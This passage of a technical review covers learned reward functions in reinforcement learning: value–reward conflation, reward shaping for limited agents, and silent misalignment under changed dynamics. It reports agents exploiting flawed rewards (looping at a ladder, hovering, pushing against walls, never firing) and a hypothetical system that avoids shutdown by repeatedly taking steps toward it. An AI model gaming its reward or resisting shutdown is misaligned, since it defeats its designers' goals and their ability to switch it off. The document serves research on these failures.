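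If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. These values are close because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step away from a reward of 20. The table shows the result of mixing these values into the true reward.

| Learned reward | At the instrumental goal | At the terminal goal | Average for staying at the instrumental goal | Average for round trips |
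|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | −1 | 20 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 5 per cent value | −0.02 | 19.99 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| 10 per cent value | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Value only | 18.63 | 19.81 | 18.63 | 0.38 |

The best policy changes when $\beta$ reaches about 0.061, so conflation of 5 per cent does no harm, but conflation of 10 per cent leads to the worst possible result.

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues generalises this within the three-state example. For any fixed minimum degree of conflation $\beta > 0$, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Their proof works whenever $\epsilon$ is less than $\beta/3$ and $M$ is greater than $9/\beta^2$. For a conflation of 10 per cent, the proof needs $M$ to exceed 900, although the calculation above shows that 20 can be enough. The theorem does not imply that slight conflation is harmful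 in every task, because how large $M$ and how small $\epsilon$ must be depends on the degree of conflation.

### How preference labels turn value into reward

Theorem 2 explains where complete conflation could come from. Marklund and colleagues assume that a judge compares two single steps from the same state $s_0$, one leading to $s_1$ and the other to $s'_1$. The judge considers both the reward already collected and the value of the state reached, and prefers the first step with probability

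$$\sigma\big(r(s_0) + V_*(s_1) - r(s_0) - V_*(s'_1)\big) = \sigma\big(V_*(s_1) - V_*(s'_1)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The program fits the reward as if judges only added up the rewards of the states in each fragment, so it predicts a probability of $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s'_1))$. With unlimited labels, the two probabilities agree only if the learned rewards of the two states differ by as much as their values do. If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

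Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. An agent that optimises the resulting reward gets the worst possible true average whenever

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right side is 1.01. Reaching the terminal goal carries a penalty of 1, so the goal is worth pursuing only if $M$ exceeds 1. Under these labels, the agent therefore fails in almost every case where the goal is worth pursuing.

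The labels alone do not make this failure inevitable. A short derivation shows that another reward fits them equally well:

$$\hat r(s, s') = r(s) + V_*(s') - V_*(s)$$

Both options start in the same state, so $r(s_0)$ and $V_*(s_0)$ cancel in every comparison, and the predicted probabilities are the same as before. But this reward is the true reward plus undiscounted potential-based shaping, with value as the potential. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, because the value does not change. A round trip earns 19, because the gains and losses in value cancel. The harmful result depends on the reward model being limited to one number per state, so that it cannot reward a change from one state to another.

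Judges who assess how good an action is, rather than how good the resulting situation is, come closer to giving a reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best available action. On average, the advantage equals the true reward plus a shaping term that uses value as the potential, so an agent can train on it without changing the best policy. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and others that makes this point. The study also found that agents did poorly when trained on learned approximations of the advantage in tasks that end.

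Judging by the thresholds, one reason may be that the best action always has an advantage of exactly 0, so an agent earns no reward for following the best route and none after the episode ends at the goal. If the approximated advantages around some loop are slightly too high and add up to a positive total, the agent earns more by repeating the loop than by finishing.

### Two properties that make the harm severe

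Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make their example so sensitive. First, the agent cannot visit the high-reward state often. Second, the agent can visit a state with high value but a reward well below average as often as it chooses.

The result in this example depends heavily on the first property. If the agent could stay at the terminal goal and receive 20 on every step, the value of the terminal goal would exceed that of the instrumental goal by 21. An agent trained on value alone would then go to the terminal goal and stay there, and the hypothesis that conflation is harmless would be correct.

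The two car tasks differ in the same way. In one, the run ends at the goal, so the car can collect the goal's reward only once but can face the goal from a distance indefinitely. In the other, the run has a fixed length and the car can park at the goal and keep collecting its reward, so a moderate reward for facing the goal does no harm.

The clearest experimental case comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward. A video shows that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed the ladder, and that the agent then stayed there instead of going on. Marklund and colleagues see this as a sign of conflation, because the agent can return to the top rung any number of times, unlike the end of the level. In another game, Private Eye, an agent moved left and right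 below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching the suspect.

Agents in these games do get stuck at intermediate stages, but this does not prove that the judges' expectations were the cause. A ladder appears in successful runs whether or not anyone values it as a means, so correlation alone could produce the same reward. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the same runs labelled twice, once by people and once by an oracle that counts only points already scored.

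Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute, and then builds up to longer periods. A reward function learned from professional therapists' sessions might reward each short period of resistance. Because a cured patient no longer needs the therapist and brings no further reward, the system could earn the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

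Their last example is a system whose designer wants it to shut down. If the learned reward also gives credit for steps towards shutting down, the system may get more reward by repeating those steps and staying on than by shutting down. This differs from the familiar argument that a system would avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for environments with the two properties to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

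Theorem 2 covers any environment with a finite number of states, but it requires unlimited labels, comparisons of single steps from a shared starting state, and judges whose expectations match the best possible behaviour. With longer fragments, the learned reward is no longer exactly the value function but some mixture of the value function and the true reward. A judge who watches a car for all 200 steps sees everything it achieves and has little reason to guess what comes next. The risk of conflating the two should therefore be greater with clips of one or two seconds, like those Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors.

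The judge in Bewley and Lecue's online car experiment was an oracle and did no such guessing, so the learned reward for facing the goal must have come from correlation alone. With human judges, correlation and guessing can both affect the learned reward for the same feature. Van Roy describes a method that addresses only the guessing. It scores each fragment by its collected reward plus the value of its last state, and learns the reward and the value as separate functions.

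## When an unintended reward makes the agent learn faster or plan better

Real agents don't always find the best behaviour for their reward, because they plan only a few steps ahead, train for a limited time or observe only part of their surroundings. Such an agent can earn more true reward by pursuing a different reward. An agent that always found the best behaviour could gain nothing this way, because pursuing the true reward would already earn it the most true reward possible.

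### A planner that cannot see the goal

Suppose a car stands at the closed end of a corridor, facing a goal 12 squares away. On each step it can move one square forward, turn around or wait. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.99. Before each step, a planner compares every sequence of five actions, picks the one with the highest predicted return and carries out its first action. If several sequences tie, it picks one at random.

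From 12 squares away, no sequence of five actions reaches the goal, so they all score 0 and the car moves at random. It takes 105 steps on average to come within five squares of the goal, and then it drives straight there. The table shows the results with different extra rewards.

| Extra reward | Average number of steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 110 |
| 0.005 for each step spent facing the goal | 19 |
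| 0.005 for each square closer to the goal | 12 |
| 0.02 for each step spent facing the goal | Never arrives |

The smaller reward for facing the goal cuts the trip to about a sixth of its original length. The car gets this reward whether it drives or waits, so it waits half the time until the goal comes within range. A reward for getting closer favors driving over waiting, and the car drives straight to the goal.

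The larger reward for facing the goal exceeds the threshold $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 here. When the car is one square from the goal, its best five-step plan is to wait for four steps and enter on the fifth. After the car waits one step, the planner replans and gets the same plan, so the car stays where it is.

The extra reward helps only because the planner looks too few steps ahead. A planner that looked 12 steps ahead would reach the goal in 12 steps with the true reward alone.

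### The best reward for a limited agent

In evolution, the reward an animal learns from differs from the standard that selects it. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but an animal learns from hunger, thirst and curiosity. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a definition. For a given learning agent and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards, the optimal reward is

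$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the agent's lifetime history in a randomly drawn environment when it learns from $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history, which serves as the true return. The history includes the agent's early mistakes, so the optimal reward depends on how the agent learns as well as on the task.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one unit of fitness each time it ate. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and it became thirsty again about ten steps after a drink, on average. It learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return for each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step.

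The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, each over a life of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 when it had just eaten. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward also penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

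The agent could observe its own thirst, so with unlimited time Q-learning would have found the best policy from a reward only for eating. The penalty for thirst probably helped because it made drinking improve the agent's reward immediately. Drinking also made eating possible, but the agent had to walk across the grid before it could eat.

In a second experiment, boxes held food that the agent could eat only during the one step when a box was half open. In one condition, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one, so the agent practised opening boxes before they held any food. When food appeared, this agent immediately collected it at nearly its full rate, while an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn how the boxes worked.

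A search over thousands of rewards selected these two for their effect on fitness. Fitting a reward to preference labels doesn't select for that effect, so any benefit to the agent's learning is a coincidence.

### How the benefit depends on the agent's limits

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) applied the idea to artificial agents and varied how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent was a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The bird sometimes needed to look eight steps ahead to find a way to the worm.

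The alternative rewards added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently. If the bird had last taken an action in its current square $c$ steps ago, the bonus for taking it again was proportional to $1 - 1/c$. With this bonus, a bird that saw no worm within its planning range searched the corridors systematically instead of wandering.

The researchers looked for the best reward separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward could help it. At a depth of 8 or more, the designer's reward was already the best. The bonus helped only at depths in between, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further.

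In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could not see the worm until it stood on the same square, and it did not remember which corridors it had already checked. The table shows the average number of worms the bird ate per 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
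| Agent that keeps track of the corridors it has checked | 115.3 |

The bird given the designer's own reward did far worse than one acting at random. The best reward found weighted the bonus almost seven times as heavily as eating, although the designer cared only about eating.

A reward can help even when the policy that maximizes it is wrong. Sorg and colleagues also trained agents to swing up a two-part arm that has a motor only at its middle joint. The true reward was −1 for each step until the tip rose above a line at height 0.5. The best alternative they found was the height of the tip minus 0.1 on each step, without discounting. An agent that kept the tip at a height of 0.4 would receive 0.3 per step indefinitely, so it would have a reason never to cross the line. The agents still finished sooner than with the true reward at every setting except the coarsest approximation of the value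 function. Presumably, swinging the arm over the line was easier than holding it just below.

### Aircraft that flew better on a learned reward

The rewards in these experiments came from a deliberate search, but Bewley and colleagues found signs of the same benefit in rewards they had fitted to preference labels. They simulated a fast jet performing three tasks: joining another aircraft on a straight course (Follow), chasing one that turned erratically (Chase) and approaching a runway (Land). Each run lasted 20 steps of about a second each, or up to 25 steps for Land.

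After each run, an oracle compared the new trajectory with several earlier ones, and the program refitted the reward. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, using 1,000 labels on 200 trajectories each time. They compared their original reward trees with a neural network and with the later version of the trees, which picks each test to reduce the number of wrongly predicted labels.

They scored the results with the oracle regret ratio:

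$$\text{ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $G$ is a median true return. The first is for agents that use the true reward directly, the second for agents that use the learned reward, and the third for agents that act at random. For example, returns of −400, −440 and −1,400 give a ratio of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A ratio of 0 means that agents do as well with the learned reward as with the true one, and a negative ratio means that they do better with the learned reward.

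The table gives the median of the ten repeats, with the best repeat in brackets.

| Task | Neural network | Later tree | Original tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

Bewley and colleagues examined the best tree for Chase, which had 17 leaves and a ratio of −0.011. The true reward for this task was

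$$R = -\big(|d - 20| + 10\,e + 5\,\rho + 100\,[z < 50]\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the other aircraft, $e$ is the angle between the jet's nose and that aircraft, $\rho$ is the jet's roll, and $z$ is its altitude. The tree used all four features and placed the altitude limit correctly, and the agent broke that limit in only eight of 500 runs. But no test in the tree used a distance below 43.3, so the tree did not identify the ideal distance of 20. One leaf gave credit for being more than 73 units away, on the strength of a single step from a run that was good for other reasons.

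The tree also used features that are not in the true reward. For example, it used closing speed to penalise the jet for moving away from the other aircraft. Bewley and colleagues saw some causal confusion in this but suggested that the extra terms might be beneficial shaping, given the negative ratio.

The agent's planner makes this plausible. It looked 10 steps ahead, and for each decision it sampled 200 sequences of actions over ten rounds, with each round focused on the best sequences from the one before. Suppose two plans end at the same distance from the other aircraft, but in one the jet is still approaching and in the other it is flying away. The true reward scores the last step of both plans equally. A penalty for moving away favours the plan in which the jet is still approaching, which will probably do better after the tenth step. The penalty could help in this way only in the first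 half of a run, because in the second half the planner's 10 steps cover everything that remains.

The evidence for helpful shaping is still weak. The tree was the best of ten, and the median tree had a ratio of +0.040, so acting on a typical tree was slightly worse than acting on the true reward. Chance variation around 0.04 may well be enough to put the best of ten repeats below zero. The gain was also small, about 1 per cent of the gap between the true reward and random flight.

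The neural network's results are better evidence that a learned reward can beat the true one. Its median on Chase was −0.030, so at least five of its ten repeats had a negative ratio. But it is hard to tell which features the network used. The improvement might come from extra terms like closing speed, or the network might have smoothed the sudden drop of 100 at the altitude limit, making good plans easier to find by sampling.

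Researchers could test the explanation by removing the closing-speed tests from the tree, merging the leaves they separate and running the same planner again. They could also let the planner look 20 steps ahead. If the closing-speed tests make up for a short lookahead, their advantage should then disappear. Bewley and colleagues ran neither experiment. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) reports the same results and repeats the explanation without testing it.

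### Faster learning from a reward that is really an advantage

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, compared learning speeds directly. They started from the idea that people judge decisions as well as results. In their simulations, the judge preferred the trajectory fragment whose actions came closer to the best available ones. A reward fitted to these preferences in the usual way approximates each action's advantage, which is its value relative to the best available action.

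A corridor example shows why the advantage is easy to learn from. Suppose the agent receives a reward of $-1$ for each step until it reaches the goal. From $d$ squares away, the best possible return is $-d$.

| Action | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 |
| Step away from the goal | −1 | −2 |

The true reward is the same for all three actions, so an agent has to reach the goal and then work out which earlier steps led there. If the advantage is used as the reward instead, the actions differ in reward immediately, and an agent that always takes the one with the highest immediate reward behaves optimally.

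Knox and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in 100 randomly generated grid worlds with obstacles, small bonuses and squares that ended the run. For each world, they fitted an approximation of the advantage to 100,000 error-free labels. Agents learned faster from this approximation than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage. Both differences were far larger than chance would explain.

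The comparison somewhat favours the learned function. The researchers tuned Q-learning's settings on ten learned functions that they already knew would lead to the best policy, and did not tune them separately for the true reward. The labels also exactly followed the rule that makes the learned function an advantage function, whereas real people follow that rule only roughly.

### When approximation errors reverse the benefit

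The learned advantage can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. When judges compare fragments of equal length, adding the same constant to every step changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The labels therefore do not fix this constant, but in tasks where the agent decides when the run ends, the constant can determine whether the agent finishes.

In the corridor, suppose the fitted advantage is too high by 0.5 everywhere. Waiting then earns −0.5 per step and a step towards the goal earns 0.5, so the agent still goes straight to the goal. If the fitted advantage is too high by 1.1, waiting earns 0.1 per step. The agent can collect this forever and has no reason to reach the goal, where the reward stops.

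Knox and colleagues generalised this to loops, which are sequences of steps that return the agent to the state where it began. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the outcome depends on the loop with the highest total learned reward.

| | Best loop has a positive total | Best loop has a negative total |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent should finish the task** | It never finishes | It finishes |
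| **The agent should carry on indefinitely** | It carries on | It ends the run |

They tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, varying the number of labels, the length of the fragments and the noise. Each run compared an agent trained on the learned function with one that always took the action with the highest learned advantage. A constant error doesn't affect the second agent, because it raises the learned advantage of every action equally. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of these differences were in the predicted direction.

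The researchers do not know what determines whether the best loop comes out positive or negative, so a designer cannot rely on the outcome. They recommend adding fragments to the data that continue past the end of a run, where nothing further happens and the reward is fixed at zero. These fragments give the learned function a reference point. Adding them moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to the correct value of zero and made the resulting agents much better.

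When the researchers instead shifted the function so that its highest value in every state was exactly zero, the two kinds of agent performed the same in all 90 worlds. But this shift is safe only if the labels reflect advantages. If the judges had added up rewards, the shift could change the best policy.

Bewley and colleagues dealt with the same freedom by fixing the sign of their rewards. For Land, where a run usually ends early because the approach has succeeded, they made every reward negative so that the agent had no incentive to prolong the run. They used positive rewards for the other two tasks, which have a fixed length, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy.

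Even where the learned advantage works as a reward, it is simpler to take the action with the highest learned advantage, which requires no further training, as Knox and colleagues point out. The faster learning therefore helps explain why a mistaken assumption about the judges often does little harm, but Knox and colleagues do not present it as a reason to make the mistake.

### How a hint reduces the exploration needed

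In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) give a theoretical account of the time saved. Without hints, an agent must in the worst case visit every state at least once to be sure of finding the best policy. With a rough estimate of each state's value, it can ignore some states.

Call the estimate $\tilde V(s)$ and the true value under the best policy $V^*(s)$. The analysis assumes that, for some factor $\beta$ of at least 1,

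$$V^*(s) \le \beta\, \tilde V(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The estimate may be too low, but never by more than the factor $\beta$. The agent can then rule out an action $a$ in state $s$ if even the most optimistic reading of the estimate is not good enough:

$$r(s,a) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde V(s')\big] < V^*(s)$$

Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 50, and a left turn brings no immediate reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 20. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the left turn is worth at most 30, so the agent can drop it and every state it could reach only by turning left. If $\beta$ is 3, the left turn might be worth 60, so the agent has to explore it.

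The agent does not know $V^*$ in advance, so it has to try the left turn a number of times before the evidence is clear. Gupta and colleagues prove that this number is limited. They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return lost over $T$ runs in comparison with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that grows only logarithmically with $T$, their bound on the regret is proportional to

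$$H \beta \tilde V_{\max} \sqrt{S_{\text{left}}\, A\, T}$$

Here $H$ is the length of a run, $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the highest estimate, $A$ is the number of actions, and $S_{\text{left}}$ is the number of states the agent could not rule out. Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per run, which is proportional to $\sqrt{S_{\text{left}}/T}$. If the hint rules out half the states, the agent reaches the same guaranteed average in half as many runs.

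Simulations in small mazes were consistent with this. When the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on one side, the estimate let it skip the other side, which greatly reduced exploration. In a corridor with only one direction to explore, the gain was much smaller. Poor estimates did little harm on an open grid, where many routes lead to the goal, but they slowed learning considerably in corridors, where a low estimate on the only route delays the agent.

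A reward for facing the goal only partly fits this theory. Suppose the estimate is 1 when a car faces the goal and 0 when it faces away. If the only route goes around an obstacle, the car has to pass through states where it faces away. The true value of these states is positive but their estimate is 0, so no factor $\beta$ satisfies the condition, and the guarantee fails. If the path to the goal were clear, the same estimate would help the car rule out turning away.

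Gupta and colleagues also use the hint more safely than reward learning does. They use it to scale the bonus the agent gets for trying unfamiliar actions and to cap the agent's estimates of how good a state could be, rather than adding it to the reward. The bonus shrinks with every visit, and the agent still pursues the true reward and eventually finds the best policy. By contrast, an incidental term in a learned reward stays at full strength no matter how long the agent trains.

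Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, give a learned function a similarly temporary role. They trained a network on runs of a randomly acting agent to predict how soon the agent would reach the goal, with a target of $0.99^m$ for a state $m$ steps before it. They then trained a new agent with potential-based shaping, using this prediction as the potential. They gradually reduced the shaping to zero during training but kept the true reward throughout. The shaping helped in the largest of their test environments, where the agent would otherwise have had the most to explore.

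### When to expect a gain

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, set two requirements for useful shaping. After some point in training, the agent should earn at least as much true reward as it would have without the shaping, and the best policy should stay the same. For a limited agent, the second requirement does not guarantee the first. A potential that is highest at the closed end of the corridor leaves the best policy unchanged, but a planner that looks five steps ahead would keep the car there forever. The second requirement may not always be necessary either, since the swinging arm's reward made hovering below the line attractive and still sped up the task.

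An unintended reward is therefore likely to help only if the agent does poorly with the true reward alone. This happens when the true reward arrives later than the agent can plan for, or so rarely that the agent seldom encounters it in training. Along most of the route, the incidental feature must also distinguish better actions from worse ones within the agent's reach. Facing the goal, for example, meets this condition in an open space but not when an obstacle blocks the way.

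The extra reward must also be too small, or too hard to collect repeatedly, for the agent to prefer it to finishing the task. Whether this holds depends on the agent as well as the reward. As an agent gets better at planning or learning, it needs the hint less and gets better at finding loops that exploit it. For example, an agent that later learned to balance the arm at a height of 0.4 would have no reason to swing it over the line.

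By these conditions, Bewley and Lecue's car had little to gain from its reward for facing the goal. Its true reward already depended on the distance to the goal at every step, so the car got feedback on its driving before it arrived. The reward for facing the goal could help mainly when a run started with the goal behind the car, because turning round does not at first bring the car any closer.

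## Good behaviour from a wrong reward, and what happens when conditions change

When an agent performs well, people have little reason to suspect its reward function. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) call faults hidden in this way "silent misalignment" and compare them to a bug in a computer program that gives no error message. The fault may never cause trouble, but it can appear suddenly when the agent starts from a new position or the effects of its actions change.

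### A pole that falls too soon

In CartPole, a common test for reinforcement learning, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to balance a pole hinged on top. In Kalra and Brown's version, the true reward was 1 for each step on which the pole leaned no more than 12 degrees and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise.

Kalra and Brown recorded an agent that pushed at random, and an oracle compared the recordings. A CartPole run normally ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. Ending runs this way would have leaked information about the true reward, so they let every run continue for 200 steps. Under random pushes, the pole usually falls long before the cart gets near the edge. Once it has fallen, the true reward is 0 wherever the cart is, so the cart's position had almost no influence on the labels.

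They fitted a small reward tree and a neural network to these labels. Before training any agent, they could see from the tree that nearly all of its decisions depended on the angle of the pole. They then trained agents from two ranges of starting positions, one near the centre, as in the recordings, and one between 2.35 and 2.45 units from it. The table gives the average true return, out of 200, over ten training runs.

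| Reward used for training | Start near the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Reward tree, averaged over its leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Reward tree, most probable leaf only | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

The neural network's lower score near the centre comes from three of the ten runs, in which the agent seems to have learned the task and then lost the skill. At the edge, a few good runs raised its average. The middle half of its runs averaged 8.8, much like the tree's.

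According to Kalra and Brown, the agents that started at the edge learned to balance the pole but did not keep the cart within the limits. The agent with the true reward scored 172 from the same start, so the task was feasible. This failure differs from that of the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin, because these agents had trained at the edge and the learned reward gave them nothing for moving back towards the centre.

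### Missing bricks and a yellow flash

Kalra and Brown also fitted reward trees to existing preference data for two Atari games. In Breakout, the player scores points by bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The learned reward was higher for screens with more bricks missing, and they found no sign that it responded to the hit itself. They call this causal confusion, because missing bricks result from the hits that earn points.

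The agents still learned to play. With the best version of the tree, they averaged 83.5 points, compared with 58.3 for agents using a neural network reward fitted to the same preferences. A few very good runs account for this lead, since the middle half of the runs averaged 29.3 with the tree and 48.9 with the network.

A short calculation shows why this confusion does so little harm. Let $h_t$ be the number of bricks hit on step $t$ and $m_t$ the number already missing when the step begins. If the wall starts complete and bricks never come back, a brick hit on step $t$ is missing on every later step. In an endless game, it therefore adds $\gamma^{t+1} + \gamma^{t+2} + \dots = \gamma^{t+1}/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted count of missing bricks, and the two returns are proportional:

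$$\sum_t \gamma^t m_t = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \sum_t \gamma^t h_t$$

A reward for missing bricks then has the same best policy as a reward for hits. The real tree does not count bricks this precisely, and the result holds only if destroyed bricks do not return. In Breakout, a new wall appears once the player clears the old one, so a very skilled agent with this reward would do better to leave the last brick standing.

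In Beam Rider, the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. The tree gave a reward of 1 when a shot seemed about to hit an enemy, but 0 when it had hit. The game marks a hit with a yellow flash, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown concluded that the learned reward had associated the flash with losing a life. In several training runs, the agents moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing, so they scored no points.

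The flash may not be the only cause. Agents trained on the neural network reward behaved the same way, and Kalra and Brown could not tell what that network had learned. The tree's rewards also lay between 0 and 1, so an agent could collect more reward by surviving longer. This incentive works in Breakout because the player survives by returning the ball, which breaks more bricks, but in Beam Rider an agent can survive by dodging enemies without shooting them.

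A confused reward is less dangerous if the agent can't collect it without doing the task. In Breakout, the agent can only make bricks disappear by hitting them. In Beam Rider, however, it can avoid yellow flashes by not playing the game properly. The danger also depends on what else is in the environment. In the grid world of Michaud and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for hiding the goal block, which it could do only by standing on it. They point out that if the world also contained an object that destroyed the block, the agent would go to that object and earn a true return of 0. When they added a second goal block, the learned reward gave distorted values, but agents trained on it still did well.

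### When the same action leads somewhere else

A change in the environment's dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state, can also turn a helpful reward into a harmful one. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this happens with potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged in the original environment. Suppose a program learns a reward for each combination of state and action, and that the result includes shaping:

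$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ led to in the training environment. If the action leads to a different state in a new environment, the learned reward still includes the potential of the old state. The gains and losses in potential no longer cancel, so the best policy can change.

For example, suppose a car receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. From a junction, the goal is three steps away on the left and seven steps away on the right. If the learned reward is each action's advantage, every step on the left route, which is the best, earns 0. The right route earns a total of −4 because it is four steps longer.

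Now a wall blocks the left passage, and a car that turns left stays at the junction. The learned reward for turning left there is still 0, whereas driving round by the right still carries a total penalty of 4. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to push against the wall forever.

This problem comes from storing the shaping as a fixed reward for an action. A reward that depended on the next state would avoid it. Staying at the junction would leave the potential unchanged, so the car would receive −1 for each push. Shaping of this form cancels under any dynamics.

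In the experiments by Knox and colleagues, the advantage helped agents learn faster because it rewards the right action immediately. For the same reason, it depends heavily on the environment it was computed in. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. They call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered.

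### Tests with a moved wall and a disabled robot

To obtain a disentangled reward, Fu and colleagues developed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). One network learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its steps look like the expert's. They split the network's score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The first part, $g(s)$, is the learned reward. It depends only on the state, so it cannot reward turning left at a particular junction. The second part, $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, can absorb any shaping.

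In small random environments with 16 states, this version recovered the true reward. When Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics, an agent trained on that reward still performed optimally. A version with $g(s,a)$ recovered a shaped advantage instead, and under the new dynamics an agent trained on that did only slightly better than acting at random.

They then tried two larger tasks. In a maze, the route to the goal led round the left side of a wall during training and the right side during testing. No method except the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently after the change. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run forwards after the researchers disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward.

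*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated both tests. The disabled robot scored 176 with the state-only reward, 46 with the state-action reward and 433 with the true reward. In both studies, the state-only reward gave about 41 per cent of the score achieved with the true reward. The 2018 paper attributes the shortfall to leaving actions out of the reward. The true reward penalises large forces at the joints, which a function of the state alone cannot represent, and the robot sometimes flipped over. A new method that kept actions in the reward but used a different kind of potential scored 348, so removing actions is not the only way to make a reward work after a particular change.

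*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) reports a less favourable result for AIRL in the maze. The table shows the average true return of newly trained agents. Values closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | 2018 repeat, moved wall | 2020 repeat, original wall | 2020 repeat, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| AIRL, state only | −8.1 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
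| AIRL, state and action | −19.3 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Fitted to preference labels | Not tested | −5.6 | −5.0 |

In the 2020 repeat, the AIRL rewards failed when used to train new agents, even in the original maze. But the agents that had learned alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 there, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the fault. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the routes those agents took and misleading elsewhere, where a new agent starts exploring.

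The reward fitted to preference labels worked in both mazes, so a learned reward with no special structure can still work after the dynamics change. However, the labels came from an oracle, and the test covered only one task and one change in dynamics.

### Which rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues prove that a learned state-only reward is disentangled under all dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward leads to the expert's exact policy in the training environment, and that environment links all its states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. They also prove that only a state-only reward can be disentangled under all dynamics.

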